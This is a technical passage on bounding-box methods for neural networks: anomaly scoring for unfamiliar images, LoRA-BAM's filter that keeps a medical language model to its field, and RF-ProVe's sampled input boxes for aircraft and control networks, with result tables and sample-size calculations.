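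*Into the Unknown* (2020) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that counts the units outside their limits and raises an alarm when there are too many. Yahiaoui and colleagues develop both ideas in bounding-box anomaly scoring (BBAS). Each class gets one box per cluster, and the number of clusters is about the square root of the number of training images in the class, so a class with 5,000 images gets about 70 boxes. BBAS compares a new image with each box of its predicted class, using either the number of limits the image violates or the total size of the violations, and takes the lowest value as the score.

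The accepted region has a different shape under each score. A threshold on the number of violations still gives a union of boxes. For example, allowing one violation in a box with three features is the same as using three boxes, each with the limits on a different feature removed. A threshold on the total size of the violations cuts the corners diagonally, like the sum of ReLU units used earlier to represent a box. A third version of BBAS averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the network's probability for each class.

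The table shows the false-alarm rate, in per cent, when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. "Far" images differ clearly from the training data, such as digits for a network trained on photographs, and "near" images are similar photographs of other things. The box results use the averaged distance score, and "best rival" is the best of the other methods with a published figure.

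| Training data | Far: boxes | Far: best rival | Near: boxes | Near: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.5 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 22.0 | 27.2 | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 22.7 | 16.5 | 68.0 | 59.8 |

Boxes compare well with more complicated methods on far images, but all these false-alarm rates are high. Even in the best case in the table, catching 95% of the unfamiliar images means rejecting more than one in six familiar ones. On near images, BBAS outperformed the other methods on two transformer networks, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.79 for the next best.

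Adding features from earlier layers raised the detection area for far images from 0.93 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it for near images from 0.80 to 0.76 on CIFAR-100. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which similar photographs share.

### Off-topic questions to a language model

In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to stop a specialised language model from answering questions outside its field. They fine-tuned a small model on medical exam questions, drew boxes around the learned features of those questions, and enlarged the boxes until 95% of a separate set of medical questions passed. The table shows the percentage of questions rejected, with 100 questions per outside subject. The comparison method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which encloses the features in one ellipsoid.

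| Questions | Boxes | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded medical questions | 3 | 7 |
| Anatomy | 55 | 25 |
| Biology | 58 | 49 |
| Nutrition | 91 | 35 |
| Computer science | 84 | 77 |
| Law | 95 | 96 |

The boxes did better on every subject except law, where the two were almost level. Tighter boxes rejected at least 99% of the questions in every outside subject, but also 77% of the reworded medical ones. The results depend on an extra training step that gives differently worded versions of a question similar features. Without it, boxes loose enough to accept 91% of the reworded questions rejected only 22% of the anatomy questions. It is also debatable whether a medical model should refuse anatomy questions.

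### Describing a trained network with boxes on its inputs

When a network has a few meaningful inputs, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, boxes on the inputs can describe the network's behaviour directly. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, present a method called RF-ProVe, released in November 2025, that looks for boxes of inputs to which a trained network gives a chosen output, such as a safe action. It works as follows:

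1. It draws 20,000 random inputs and runs the network on them.
2. It trains many shallow decision trees, whose leaves are boxes, to predict the network's output.
3. It selects the leaves in which every sampled input gives the chosen output.
4. If a selected box contains fewer than n samples, it draws n new inputs from the box and discards the box if any of them gives a different output.

If less than a share R of a box gives the chosen output, the probability that n random inputs from the box all give it is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ = δ keeps this probability below δ and gives n = ln δ / ln R. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n rounds up to 1,379. A box in which more than 0.5% of inputs give a different output then has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test, whatever the network or the number of input dimensions.

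This confidence applies to each box separately. With 1,000 candidate boxes, the chance that at least one bad box passes could be much higher. Reducing δ to one in a million for each box would bring that chance back to at most one in a thousand and only double n, to 2,757.

Marzari and colleagues tested RF-ProVe on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and guiding an aircraft back into formation. They compared it with PREMAP, a slower method that proves its regions contain no wrong inputs. Coverage is the estimated share of the target region that lies in the boxes.

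| Task | Boxes, RF-ProVe | Boxes, PREMAP | Coverage, RF-ProVe | Coverage, PREMAP | Time, RF-ProVe | Time, PREMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 15 | 15 | 90.5% | 90.8% | 0.3 s | 12.8 s |
| Pole balancing | 22 | 66 | 76.8% | 75.5% | 4.5 s | 32.4 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 42 | 97 | 75.6% | 75.1% | 59 s | 85 s |
| Aircraft formation | 136 | 1,002 | 90.1% | 78.7% | 66 s | 656 s |

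The target was 90% coverage for the two aircraft tasks and 75% for the others, so PREMAP fell short only on the last task. An exact method needed 131 boxes and almost two hours for collision avoidance. RF-ProVe's boxes contained between 0.06% and 0.3% wrong inputs. Sampling new inputs made a large difference, since without it the formation task gave 308 boxes with 3.4% wrong inputs.

The paper also proves a lower bound on coverage, but the proof assumes that the target region is itself a union of boxes. It also requires far more samples than the experiments used: more than 1,379 × 32² ≈ 1.4 million for trees of depth 5, as in the experiments, even with only two input variables. The coverage figures in the table come instead from testing 10,000 random inputs.

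A box that passes RF-ProVe's test compactly describes a region where a controller probably behaves as intended. It is not a certificate in the sense used so far, because the controller may behave wrongly on up to 0.5% of the box's inputs, possibly including some right next to a given input. An exact verifier would still have to check each box before anyone relied on it as a guarantee.

In further tests on artificial problems with up to 30 inputs and a looser setting of R = 0.95, coverage stayed above 75% and errors below 5%. Marzari and colleagues left out images because boxes on pixels would have no useful meaning for a safety analysis.
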